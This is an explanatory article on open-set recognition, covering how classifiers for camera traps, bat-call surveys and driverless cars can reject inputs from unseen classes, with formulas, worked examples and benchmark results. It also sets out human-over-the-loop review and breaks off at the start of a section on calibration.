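# Open-set recognition and human review in sensing systems that meet unseen classes and events

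## What goes wrong when a sensor meets something its classifier was never taught?

Open-set recognition is the task of identifying an input's class if the classifier has learned that class, and rejecting the input if it belongs to none of the learned classes. The task arises wherever a sensor feeds an automatic classifier, such as a camera trap in a forest, a microphone on a bat survey, a radar at an airfield or the cameras of a driverless car. The classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, and its designers usually assume that every later input will belong to one of them. This closed-set (or closed-world) assumption routinely fails outside the laboratory, because animals arrive from elsewhere and manufacturers release new vehicles and drones. Rejected inputs still need handling, so the subject also includes the people who review them.

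Teaching a classifier more classes delays this problem but does not remove it. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) points to SpeciesNet, a camera-trap system built with more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species. SpeciesNet is still a closed-world model, so it labels an animal outside those species as one of them.

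### From signal to action

*ChiroEcho* (Ghani, Eversteijn et al., 2026) describes a classifier of European bat calls. A detector in the field records ultrasound. Software slows the recording tenfold, cuts it into 20-second segments and turns each segment into a spectrogram, a picture of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over time. A neural network, the encoder, condenses the spectrogram into a list of numbers called features. A final layer then computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. Of these scores, 35 are for bat species and one is for noise without bats. The last step is to act on the scores. In a bat survey, this means recording the best-scoring species as present at that place on that night, while a classifier in a car might trigger the brakes.

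Between scores and action most classifiers insert the softmax function, which converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ known classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Every exponential is positive, and the formula divides each one by the sum of them all, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Take a camera-trap classifier that knows only foxes, badgers and deer, with invented scores for three photographs:

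| Photograph | Scores (fox, badger, deer) | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A fox | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 |
| A raccoon dog | 1, −2, −3 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 |
| A fallen umbrella | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The raccoon dog, a species absent from training, scores three points lower than the fox on every class, so all three known classes fit it worse. But softmax still labels it a fox with 94% probability, because subtracting the same amount from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Softmax preserves the differences between scores but not their overall level. Even the umbrella, the best case, gets an even split among fox, badger and deer. No set of scores can produce "none of these", because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes.

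Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, traced part of the problem to the "closed nature" of the softmax layer. Their network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark. They report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs received a low probability for every class. *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021) attributes the problem to softmax measuring how likely a known class is relative to the other known classes.

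A strange input can produce lopsided scores because training rewards a network only for separating the classes it is taught. A network trained to tell trucks from cars learns whatever features separate the two, and nothing pushes it to learn what separates both from dogs. If a dog happens to share some of the truck features, the network will call it a truck, perhaps with great confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They also tested a similar case by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then giving it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats.

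A classifier can also be highly confident about an input that is very unlike its training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about the common type of network whose units pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. If almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually stays in a single region, where every class score is a straight line in $\alpha$. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the lines have different slopes, so the gaps between them grow without limit and the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. The theorem does not directly cover camera images, as Hein and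 colleagues note, because pixel values have a maximum, but it shows that confidence does not have to fall with distance from the training data.

A classifier without softmax can still mislabel unfamiliar classes, even though its scores no longer have to sum to one. ChiroEcho, for example, gives each species an independent yes-or-no score. Ghani and colleagues trained a version of it without two species of pipistrelle, then tested it on recordings of both. Of 44 segments of the Madeira pipistrelle, 41 (93.2%) had the common pipistrelle as their top-ranked class. Of 803 segments of Kuhl's pipistrelle, 300 (37.4%) had Nathusius' pipistrelle as their top-ranked class, more than any other class. The model had a noise class, but it was trained on recordings without bats, not on unfamiliar species. These counts show that the errors can be systematic, but not that the model was confident, because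 they cover only which class ranked first and not how high its score was. A survey that recorded only the top label would have repeatedly listed a common species in place of an island one, with no erratic results to arouse suspicion. Open-set methods therefore add a rejection score, which is meant to be higher the less an input fits any known class.

### Four situations that look alike from the outside

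An operator who finds a wrong or hesitant label has to ask what kind of trouble produced it, because the remedies differ.

| Situation | Sensing example | Would more training data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen class: the class occurs in use but was absent from training | A Madeira pipistrelle recorded by a classifier that has no such class | Only for the classes one manages to add |
| Unseen event: the system was not designed for the situation, even if each thing in it is familiar | Traffic lights riding past on the back of a truck | Only for events someone has foreseen |
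| Ambiguous input: it comes from a known class but could plausibly be two or more | A call that two related bat species both make | Mostly not |
| Known class under changed conditions | A familiar bird on a new type of microphone; a deer at night or in fog | Largely yes, with data from the new conditions |

Training the classifier on recordings of the Madeira pipistrelle would help it recognize that species, but not detect the next species missing from its list. Such recordings may also be hard to get. ChiroEcho's training data cover 35 of the 48 native European bat species, and the missing ones tend to be those that few people have recorded. More data on the classes already in the list are no substitute and can even hurt. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks and to estimate the uncertainty in its own parameters, which many researchers use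 to flag unfamiliar inputs. As the training set grew, that uncertainty shrank, and the classifier became worse at flagging inputs from other classes.

Unseen events differ from unseen classes in that the classifier may have made no mistake. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) discusses a Tesla whose driver assistance disengaged behind a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. Even a detector with perfect uncertainty estimates would have reported traffic lights, because the objects were real traffic lights and only their relation to the truck was odd. In the paper's driving simulations of such scenes, with stop signs on billboards and traffic lights in transit, the car stopped in the middle of intersections and on the freeway. An event can also be odd because of its extent, as when every traffic signal in a district goes dark at once.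 Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) covers one such event, the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Since the objects are familiar, a monitor for unseen events has to assess the car's action as well as the image. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) base their test on this in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. For example, a car should stop for a charged fire hose lying across the lane but not for a stop sign printed on a billboard. They wrote 112 scenarios, each with a right and a wrong response, and derived 42 of them from documented incidents. On 235 computer-generated clips, a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and answers in text) caught 59 of 110 wrong actions from the video alone. It caught 85 when it first had to state what the scene required and then compare that with how the car moved. A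 variant with hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Developers can and do add training examples after each such failure, but Elhafsi and colleagues object that safety-critical work cannot wait for the failure first. There is also no obvious end to the odd combinations of ordinary things.

Ambiguity is common in bat surveys. Echolocation calls vary with habitat and flight behaviour as well as species, and the calls of related species overlap so much that even experienced bat workers struggle to tell them apart. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few examples, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data themselves. More examples reduce only epistemic uncertainty. If two species produce the same call in the same setting, more recordings will confirm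 the overlap but will not show which species made a particular call. A longer recording or a second sensor might help.

An ambiguous input and an unseen class can produce the same probabilities. An even split between two kinds of bat may mean that the input is one of the two or something else altogether. Li and colleagues tested how well measures of a model's uncertainty separate these cases on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by comparing pictures that contain objects from several known classes with pictures of unseen classes. The measures scored only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) makes the same distinction when comparing methods. Older classifiers with a reject option turn away inputs near the boundary between two known classes, but an unseen object can lie far from every boundary,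 where such a classifier is most confident.

The last situation, a familiar thing under unfamiliar conditions, is the easiest to fix and probably the easiest to mistake for an unseen class. According to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), camera-trap models tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals, and their accuracy routinely drops at a new site. The paper also predicts that models will need fine-tuning, or further training, on images from cameras with new infrared sensors. Similarly, many bird classifiers learn from recordings made by pointing a directional microphone at one bird, but are then used with recorders that pick up sound from every direction. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) warns that this shift can make the classifiers' probabilities less reliable, and that an overconfident model will fail to flag clips that a person should hear.

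### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

Open-set recognition is often confused with out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. If all the training photographs were taken in daylight, a strict out-of-distribution detector would discard a night-time infrared image of a deer, but an open-set recognition system has to keep the image and label it a deer. Huo and colleagues use this case to argue against simply running an out-of-distribution detector first and a classifier second.

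In practice, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection overlap. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that most research on out-of-distribution detection also looks for new classes, and that for classification the two fields largely work on the same problem with different test sets. They allow for exceptions such as medical images, where a cautious designer may want to reject any input that departs from the training data, even if it belongs to a known class. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group and looks for departures from it, without having to say which normal class an input belongs to. An alarm for any unusual sound uses anomaly detection, whereas a bat survey that must also name the usual bats needs open-set recognition.

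### Where the people stand

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, the PDPC, supplies a widely usable vocabulary for human involvement. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), in the second edition of 21 January 2020, distinguishes three degrees:

- Human-in-the-loop: the person keeps full control and the system only recommends. Nothing happens until the person acts. The framework's example is a doctor who consults AI about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis.
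- Human-over-the-loop: the system acts by itself while a person monitors or supervises, and can take over when the model encounters "unexpected or undesirable events". The person can also adjust settings while the system runs, as a driver does with satellite navigation.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts without oversight and without any option of human override, as an online shop's product recommendations may do.

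The framework treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for one arrangement. It bases the degree of human involvement mainly on the probability and severity of harm, but also on feasibility, since having a person approve each decision would be impractical in a driverless vehicle. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to take control, with enough information to decide sensibly, and that the system shut down safely where human control is impossible. The framework is voluntary guidance, and a newer one for AI agents, which Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), builds on it.

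The middle degree is the natural choice for sensing systems because they produce too much data for a person to approve every label. However, a supervisor can take over at an unexpected event only if something shows that the event is unexpected, a condition the definition leaves unstated. If a raccoon dog is labelled "fox, 94%", the supervisor has no sign that anything unexpected has happened.

A hypothetical network of cameras and microphones across a large nature reserve records 10,000 detections a day. A detection is one image or sound clip that contains something to classify. A classifier with a fixed list of species labels each detection and files the result without waiting for approval. A small staff supervises and can inspect or correct any record, an arrangement called human-over-the-loop. The base rate of unseen classes, which is the share of all detections that come from them, is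 assumed to be 1%. The rest come from known classes, though some are ambiguous and some were recorded in fog or at night. The operator of a real network would not know the base rate, because the classifier would already have filed the detections from unseen classes under the names of familiar species.

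## How can a classifier tell that an input belongs to none of its classes?

A classifier can reject unfamiliar inputs only if it limits how far each known class extends, and most classifiers set no limit. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) based the first formal definition of the problem on this observation. Its example is the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the training examples on either side. If dogs lie on one side and birds and frogs on the other, the classifier labels everything on the first side a dog, however far it is from the training examples, including any raccoon that falls there.

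### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training examples open space, and the danger of assigning a known class there open space risk. For a single class of interest, let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier assigns that class and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the part of open space that receives the label, and $S_o$ a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training examples of the class. The risk is then

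$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

which is the share of the class's labelled territory that lies far from any example. If a classifier labels 50 square units of a two-dimensional space "fox" and only 10 of them lie near training photographs of foxes, the open space risk is 40/50, or 0.8. Shrinking the territory lowers the risk but eventually cuts off genuine foxes. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and the constant $\lambda$ sets their weight.

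The definition does not fix how far "far" is, or in what space to measure it. Scheirer and colleagues' own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that a class fills a slab instead of half the space. Mahdavi and Carvalho object that this still does not bound a class, and indeed a slab runs on for ever between its two faces. A later definition, which *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) sets out, draws a ball $B_r(x_i)$ of radius $r$ around every training example $x_i$ and counts whatever lies outside all the balls as open space:

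$$O = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

As for the space, Bendale and Boult argued for measuring distance between a network's internal features rather than between pixels.

Open space risk is a ratio of volumes and doesn't account for how often unseen classes appear in each part of the space. Scheirer and colleagues left out these frequencies because nobody knows the distribution of the unknown classes. A classifier can therefore have a low open space risk and still mislabel most animals from unseen classes if they resemble known ones.

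### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest rejection scores use only the numbers that a trained classifier already produces. With class scores (logits) $z_k$ and softmax probabilities $p_k$, the three common ones are

$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{logit}} = -\max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

All three rise as the input looks less familiar, and each needs a threshold, whose choice is a problem of its own. For the three invented camera-trap photographs, they come out as follows:

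| Photograph | Scores (fox, badger, deer) | Softmax score | Logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fox | 4, 1, 0 | 0.064 | −4 | −4.07 |
| A raccoon dog | 1, −2, −3 | 0.064 | −1 | −1.07 |
| A fallen umbrella | 0, 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0 | −1.10 |

The softmax score cannot separate the raccoon dog from the fox at any threshold. The other two scores can separate them because they keep the overall level of the raw class scores, which softmax cancels.

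In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the softmax score, usually called maximum softmax probability. They knew its weakness, as their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score is still useful because genuine digits tend to get even higher confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the score separates familiar inputs from foreign ones with the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 96% against a mixture of scene photographs and noise. A text classifier reached 75% when it had to detect newsgroup subjects left out of its training, a task closer to meeting an unseen species.

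When many known classes look alike, a threshold on maximum softmax probability may also reject a familiar but ambiguous input, such as a call that two related bat species both make. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, recommended the maximum logit for this reason. The gain was negligible on CIFAR-10, whose classes differ clearly (an AUROC of 90.22% against 90.08%), but on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that increase came from artificial test images, such as computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On real photographs of scene types outside the 365, it rose only from 61% to 64%. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that can give one image several labels and therefore score each class independently. On photographs with several objects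 each, applying softmax to such scores lowered the AUROC by 19.6%.

Energy sums over all the classes instead of taking only the best one. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, showed how it relates to the softmax score:

$$\log \max_k p_k = s_{\text{energy}} + \max_k z_k$$

For familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and the top logit high, so adding the two cancels much of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network assigned 100% confidence to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 99% to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs, the network accepted an average of 51% of the images from six foreign collections using the softmax score and 33% using energy. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six collections.

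Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, so that rare inputs get high energy. But ordinary training does not force an unfamiliar input to have high energy, because the standard loss depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same amount to every score of an input changes its energy but not the loss.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced as a replacement for softmax, was an early attempt to give a deep network an explicit "unknown" output. It compares the whole pattern of an input's class scores with the usual pattern for each class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for example, normally also raises the scores of other sharks and of whales, but not those of baseballs. The method has four steps:

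1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these examples lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest, in their tests).
3. For a new input, take the $\alpha$ top-ranked classes. For the class of rank $i$, at distance $d_i$, the fitted distribution gives the probability $F_i(d_i)$ that the input is an outlier. Multiply the class score by the weight $\omega_i$ below.
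4. Give the amounts removed to a new class 0, "unknown", and apply softmax to all the scores together.

$$F_i(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_i}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}, \qquad \omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}F_i(d_i), \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_i (1-\omega_i)\,z_i$$

The constants $\tau_i$, $\lambda_i$ and $\kappa_i$ come from the fit. Suppose the scores are 10, 2 and 1, so softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.9%. If that class gets a weight of 0.3 and the others keep their scores, its score drops to 3 and "unknown" receives the other 7, which gives "unknown" a probability of 97%. OpenMax rejects an input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

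Bendale and Boult proved that thresholding the "unknown" probability limits open space risk, measured in the space of class scores. They tested a network with 1,000 classes on 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 images from 360 unseen categories and 15,000 "fooling" images, which a program had generated to draw confident but absurd labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold, or about 4% of the total. This gain is weak evidence about unseen categories alone, because it also includes results on fooling images, which OpenMax handled especially well. Bendale and Boult say the main weakness is that an unfamiliar class, such as a new kind of shark, may produce nearly the same pattern as a familiar one, so they kept the second test for low probability.

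### Distances in feature space

The most direct way to detect an input far from the training data is to measure how far away it is. The simplest version represents each class $c$ by a prototype, usually the mean $\mu_c$ of its training features, and uses the distance from the input's features $h(x)$ to the nearest prototype. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of the features:

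$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c\, \bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, pooled over all the classes. A deviation of 5 units counts as 1 if the feature usually varies by 5 units within a class, but as 10 if it usually varies by half a unit. Lee and colleagues took the idea from a textbook result that if the features in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The ordinary classifier and the distance test can thus share the same assumptions about the data.

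A small example shows how differently they can behave. Suppose a camera-trap classifier reduces each photograph to two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Foxes centre on (4, 0), badgers on (0, 4) and deer on (0, 0). The three species are equally common, and each forms a round bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The ideal softmax classifier then has the scores

$$z_{\text{fox}} = 4x_1 - 8, \qquad z_{\text{badger}} = 4x_2 - 8, \qquad z_{\text{deer}} = 0$$

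In this example, the softmax test accepts an input if its top probability is at least 0.9. The distance test accepts an input if its squared distance to the nearest centre is at most 9.21, a limit that includes 99% of inputs from each species.

| Input | Features | Top softmax probability | Energy | Squared distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical fox | (4, 0) | 0.9997 | −8.0 | 0 |
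| A blurred animal | (2, 2) | 0.333 | −1.1 | 8 |
| An object unlike any known class | (12, 2) | over 0.9999 | −40.0 | 68 |
| An unseen species that resembles a fox | (5, 1) | over 0.9999 | −12.0 | 2 |

The strange object passes the softmax test with more confidence than the typical fox but fails the distance test by a wide margin. The log-probabilities of all three classes contain the term $-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, which falls steeply as the input moves away from the origin, but softmax cancels this shared term. Energy does not help either, because the fox score keeps growing to the right, and the object's energy of −40 makes it look more familiar than the fox. The softmax test rejects the blurred animal as ambiguous, but the animal lies near enough to the known classes to pass the distance test. The fox-like species passes both tests, and no threshold on any of these scores will reject it without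 also rejecting many real foxes.

Some networks provably avoid high confidence in the known classes when an input is far from the training data. Hein and colleagues, whose theorem explains the high confidence on the strange object, also proved that radial basis function networks, which compute class scores from an input's distance to training examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from all the examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a standard network and proves that this class eventually outweighs the others as the input moves away from the training data.

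The distance score did well on real networks only when combined with other techniques. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs. Maximum softmax probability then detected 32% of house-number photographs, and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Detection with the Mahalanobis score rose to 96% when they also shifted each image slightly towards the nearest class and combined distances from several layers of the network. ODIN, an earlier method that refines the softmax score, detected 87%. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version of the score that ignores the separate classes worked as well as the original, so the score may measure how unusual an input is overall more than how poorly it fits any one class. Another variant, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution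 Detection* (2024) lists among the standard ones, uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example and needs no assumption about the shape of the clouds.

Distance methods also make it easy to add classes. Once people have identified a batch of rejected photographs as raccoon dogs, the operator can add the species by computing the batch's mean and updating the covariance, without retraining the network.

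### Training with stand-in unknowns

The scores described so far use the network as it is. Another approach trains the network on examples from outside the known classes, which stand in for the unknown inputs it may meet later. The oldest version adds a "background" class for these examples. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that this forces the network to put all unknown inputs, however varied, in one region of feature space. They trained a network to read digits, with letters as the background class, and then gave it characters from the Devanagari script. Most landed in the background region, but many fell among the digits and got high probabilities as digits.

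Their entropic open-set loss drops the extra class and trains the network to be undecided about stand-ins. For $C$ known classes, the loss for an input $x$ is

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a stand-in} \end{cases}$$

The second line is smallest when every class gets the probability $1/C$. If the final layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zeros produces this result because it makes all the class scores zero. Dhamija and colleagues also noticed that unknown inputs tend to produce shorter feature vectors than known ones. Their objectosphere loss increases this difference by adding penalties for known examples whose feature vectors are shorter than a set minimum and for stand-ins whose vectors have nonzero length. *Raman Spectroscopy*, which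 identifies substances by how they scatter laser light, provides a test on a sensor.

 

*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) trained a classifier for 20 amino acids with the entropic loss and again with the objectosphere loss. The objectosphere loss produced 89% fewer inconclusive results.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. Their loss penalises known examples whose energy rises above one limit and stand-ins whose energy falls below another. The stand-ins came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge web collection. This training cut the share of foreign images that the CIFAR-10 network accepted from 33% to 3.3%. Outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains softmax on stand-ins, accepted 8.5%. Training on stand-ins thus made far more difference than the choice between softmax and energy. But a web collection that large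 probably contains images much like those in the test sets, and a reserve has no comparable collection of recordings of species that are new to it.

Designers who lack suitable examples of unknown inputs can make some. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, including the most misleading image they could find near each one. This lowered confidence on noise and on several unrelated image collections. Other methods use a generative network to invent unknowns that resemble the known classes. Zhao, Fang and colleagues warn in *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) that these may not match the real unknowns, and say that most recent work has turned to other approaches. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) describes one that needs no outside examples. For each class, it learns "reciprocal points", which represent what the class is not.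 It indirectly bounds the open space by keeping the class's examples within a limited distance of these points.

### Uncertainty from ensembles and evidence

A further family looks for signs that the network's answer rests on little information. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same classes, and its output is the average of their probabilities:

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}(x)$$

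If three networks each give 90% to a different species and 5% to each of the other two, the average is 33% for each species, and a threshold on the top probability rejects the input. Averaging corrects the overconfidence of single networks only where they disagree. If all three have learned that a bushy tail means a fox, they will all classify a raccoon dog as a fox.

Evidential networks need only one model. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and in the usual formulation the uncertainty is

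$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

With three classes, zero evidence gives $u = 1$, and 27 units of evidence give $u = 0.1$. The network's output can therefore show that no class fits, which a softmax output cannot. Zhao and colleagues object that the features a look-alike shares with a known class can supply plenty of evidence for that class.

### Unknowns that resemble a known class

By 2025 the unsolved part of the problem was recognizing unseen classes that resemble known ones, such as a fox-like animal, rather than objects unlike any known class. Better features do not remove this problem. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) compared an older image network with DINOv2, a stronger one, on photographs of aircraft, using maximum softmax probability. With DINOv2, the classifier accepted and correctly named 50% of known aircraft,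 up from 10%. But it also accepted 87% of the unseen aircraft to which it gave at least 90% confidence, up from 48%.

Zhao and colleagues attacked look-alikes in November 2025 with a method in two parts. The first adds random noise to the parameters of a trained network, makes seven or nine such copies, and compares their average output with the original:

$$\mu(x) = \bigl\lVert\, g\bigl(\bar q(x)\bigr) - g\bigl(q(x)\bigr) \bigr\rVert, \qquad g(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

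Here $q(x)$ is the list of probabilities from the original network, $\bar q(x)$ is the average of the lists from the noisy copies, and $g$ acts on each probability separately. The double bars denote the length of the difference. This method labels an input unknown if $\mu$ is *low*, whereas ensemble methods treat disagreement as a sign of an unknown. The reasoning is that noise shifts the outputs for known inputs in a consistent direction, while the outputs for unknown inputs fluctuate around the original output and the fluctuations cancel in the average.

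The first test often misses unknown inputs that resemble a known class. The second part therefore trains a classifier to distinguish the inputs already labelled unknown from the known training data, and uses it to find more unknowns among the remaining inputs. A decision tree trained on the enlarged set then checks the rest.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three collections of network traffic from industrial control systems, hiding a random half of the classes during training. On GAS, the hardest collection, the method classified 95.3% of inputs correctly, against 89.1% for the best rival and 74.5% for OpenMax. It recognised 88.7% of the unknowns, against 81.9% for the best rival. On the other two collections, it led the best rival by less than 0.1 percentage points. Most of the success came from the method's second part, since the noise test alone scored 73% on GAS and 72% on another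 collection.

Two features of the design make these results look better than they would be in practice. Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings on validation data that included the hidden classes, which a real operator could not do. The later classifiers also learn from the same inputs they then classify, so a reserve could run such a method overnight on a day's stored detections, but not on a single photograph as it arrives.

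Chen and colleagues took a different route in May 2026 with EGUR-A. Most rejection scores measure whether an input looks familiar in general. EGUR-A takes the class $c$ that the classifier proposes and checks whether the input looks like a member of that class in particular. It makes four checks in feature space:

- how near the input lies to training examples of class $c$, with a separate limit for each class;
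- whether it lies clearly nearer to them than to the examples of any other class;
- what fraction of its nearest neighbours belong to class $c$;
- whether the centre of class $c$ is clearly nearer than the next centre.

Each check yields a strength $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the weakest one decides the local risk. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the risk is 0.9, whereas averaging would have hidden the failed check. EGUR-A then adds a general measure, the residual risk, which grows as the features depart from the directions in which known inputs vary:

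$$r_{\text{local}} = 1 - \min_j s_j, \qquad r = \alpha\, r_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{residual}}$$

It accepts the input if $r$ is below a threshold. Both the threshold and the weight $\alpha$ come from known-class data alone.

The tests used 100 known and 100 unseen bird species, 50 known and 50 unseen aircraft types, and 500 known ImageNet classes with 980 unseen ones chosen to be hard. Chen and colleagues focused on the most dangerous errors, which are inputs from unseen classes that the classifier labels with at least 90% confidence. The table gives the share of these inputs that each method accepted at the same false rejection rate. ViM, a 2022 score that relies on the residual, was the strongest older method.

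| Test | False rejection rate | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 24% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest confident look-alikes in all three tests, but its lead over ViM was only two to five percentage points. Across all unseen inputs, not just the confident ones, ViM did slightly better than EGUR-A on aircraft and ImageNet, and maximum softmax probability did better on birds (accepting 9.7% against EGUR-A's 11.6%). On ImageNet, the residual alone accepted 32.3% of the confident look-alikes, fewer than the full method. The checks on the proposed class therefore seem to help when the known classes form distinct clusters, as the birds do, and to add little when hundreds of classes overlap.

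Chen and colleagues still use older scores as baselines (maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, and the prototype and nearest-neighbour distances), and Zhao and colleagues use OpenMax. A 2021 survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called maximum softmax probability a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat, and this is still true on the birds. Distance alone does not reliably reject look-alikes either. At its default threshold, the prototype score accepted 58% of the unseen birds and 92% of the unseen aircraft.

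Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EGUR-A cannot separate an unseen class from a known one if the unseen class's features fully overlap with those of the known class. It also wrongly rejects some inputs from known classes. If the reserve's classifier had the false rejection rate of the ImageNet test, the lowest of the three, it would reject 2,376 of the 9,900 daily detections from known classes to catch some of the 100 from unseen ones.

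## What does it take to calibrate the decision to reject?

A rejection score ranks inputs from familiar to strange. To act on it, an operator needs a threshold and, ideally, the probability that an input with a given score comes from an unseen class. Both depend on facts about the deployment that are not in the classifier's training data.

### Calibration on known classes

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated classifier gives 100 labels with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as follows, where $\hat Y$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the stated confidence:

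$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

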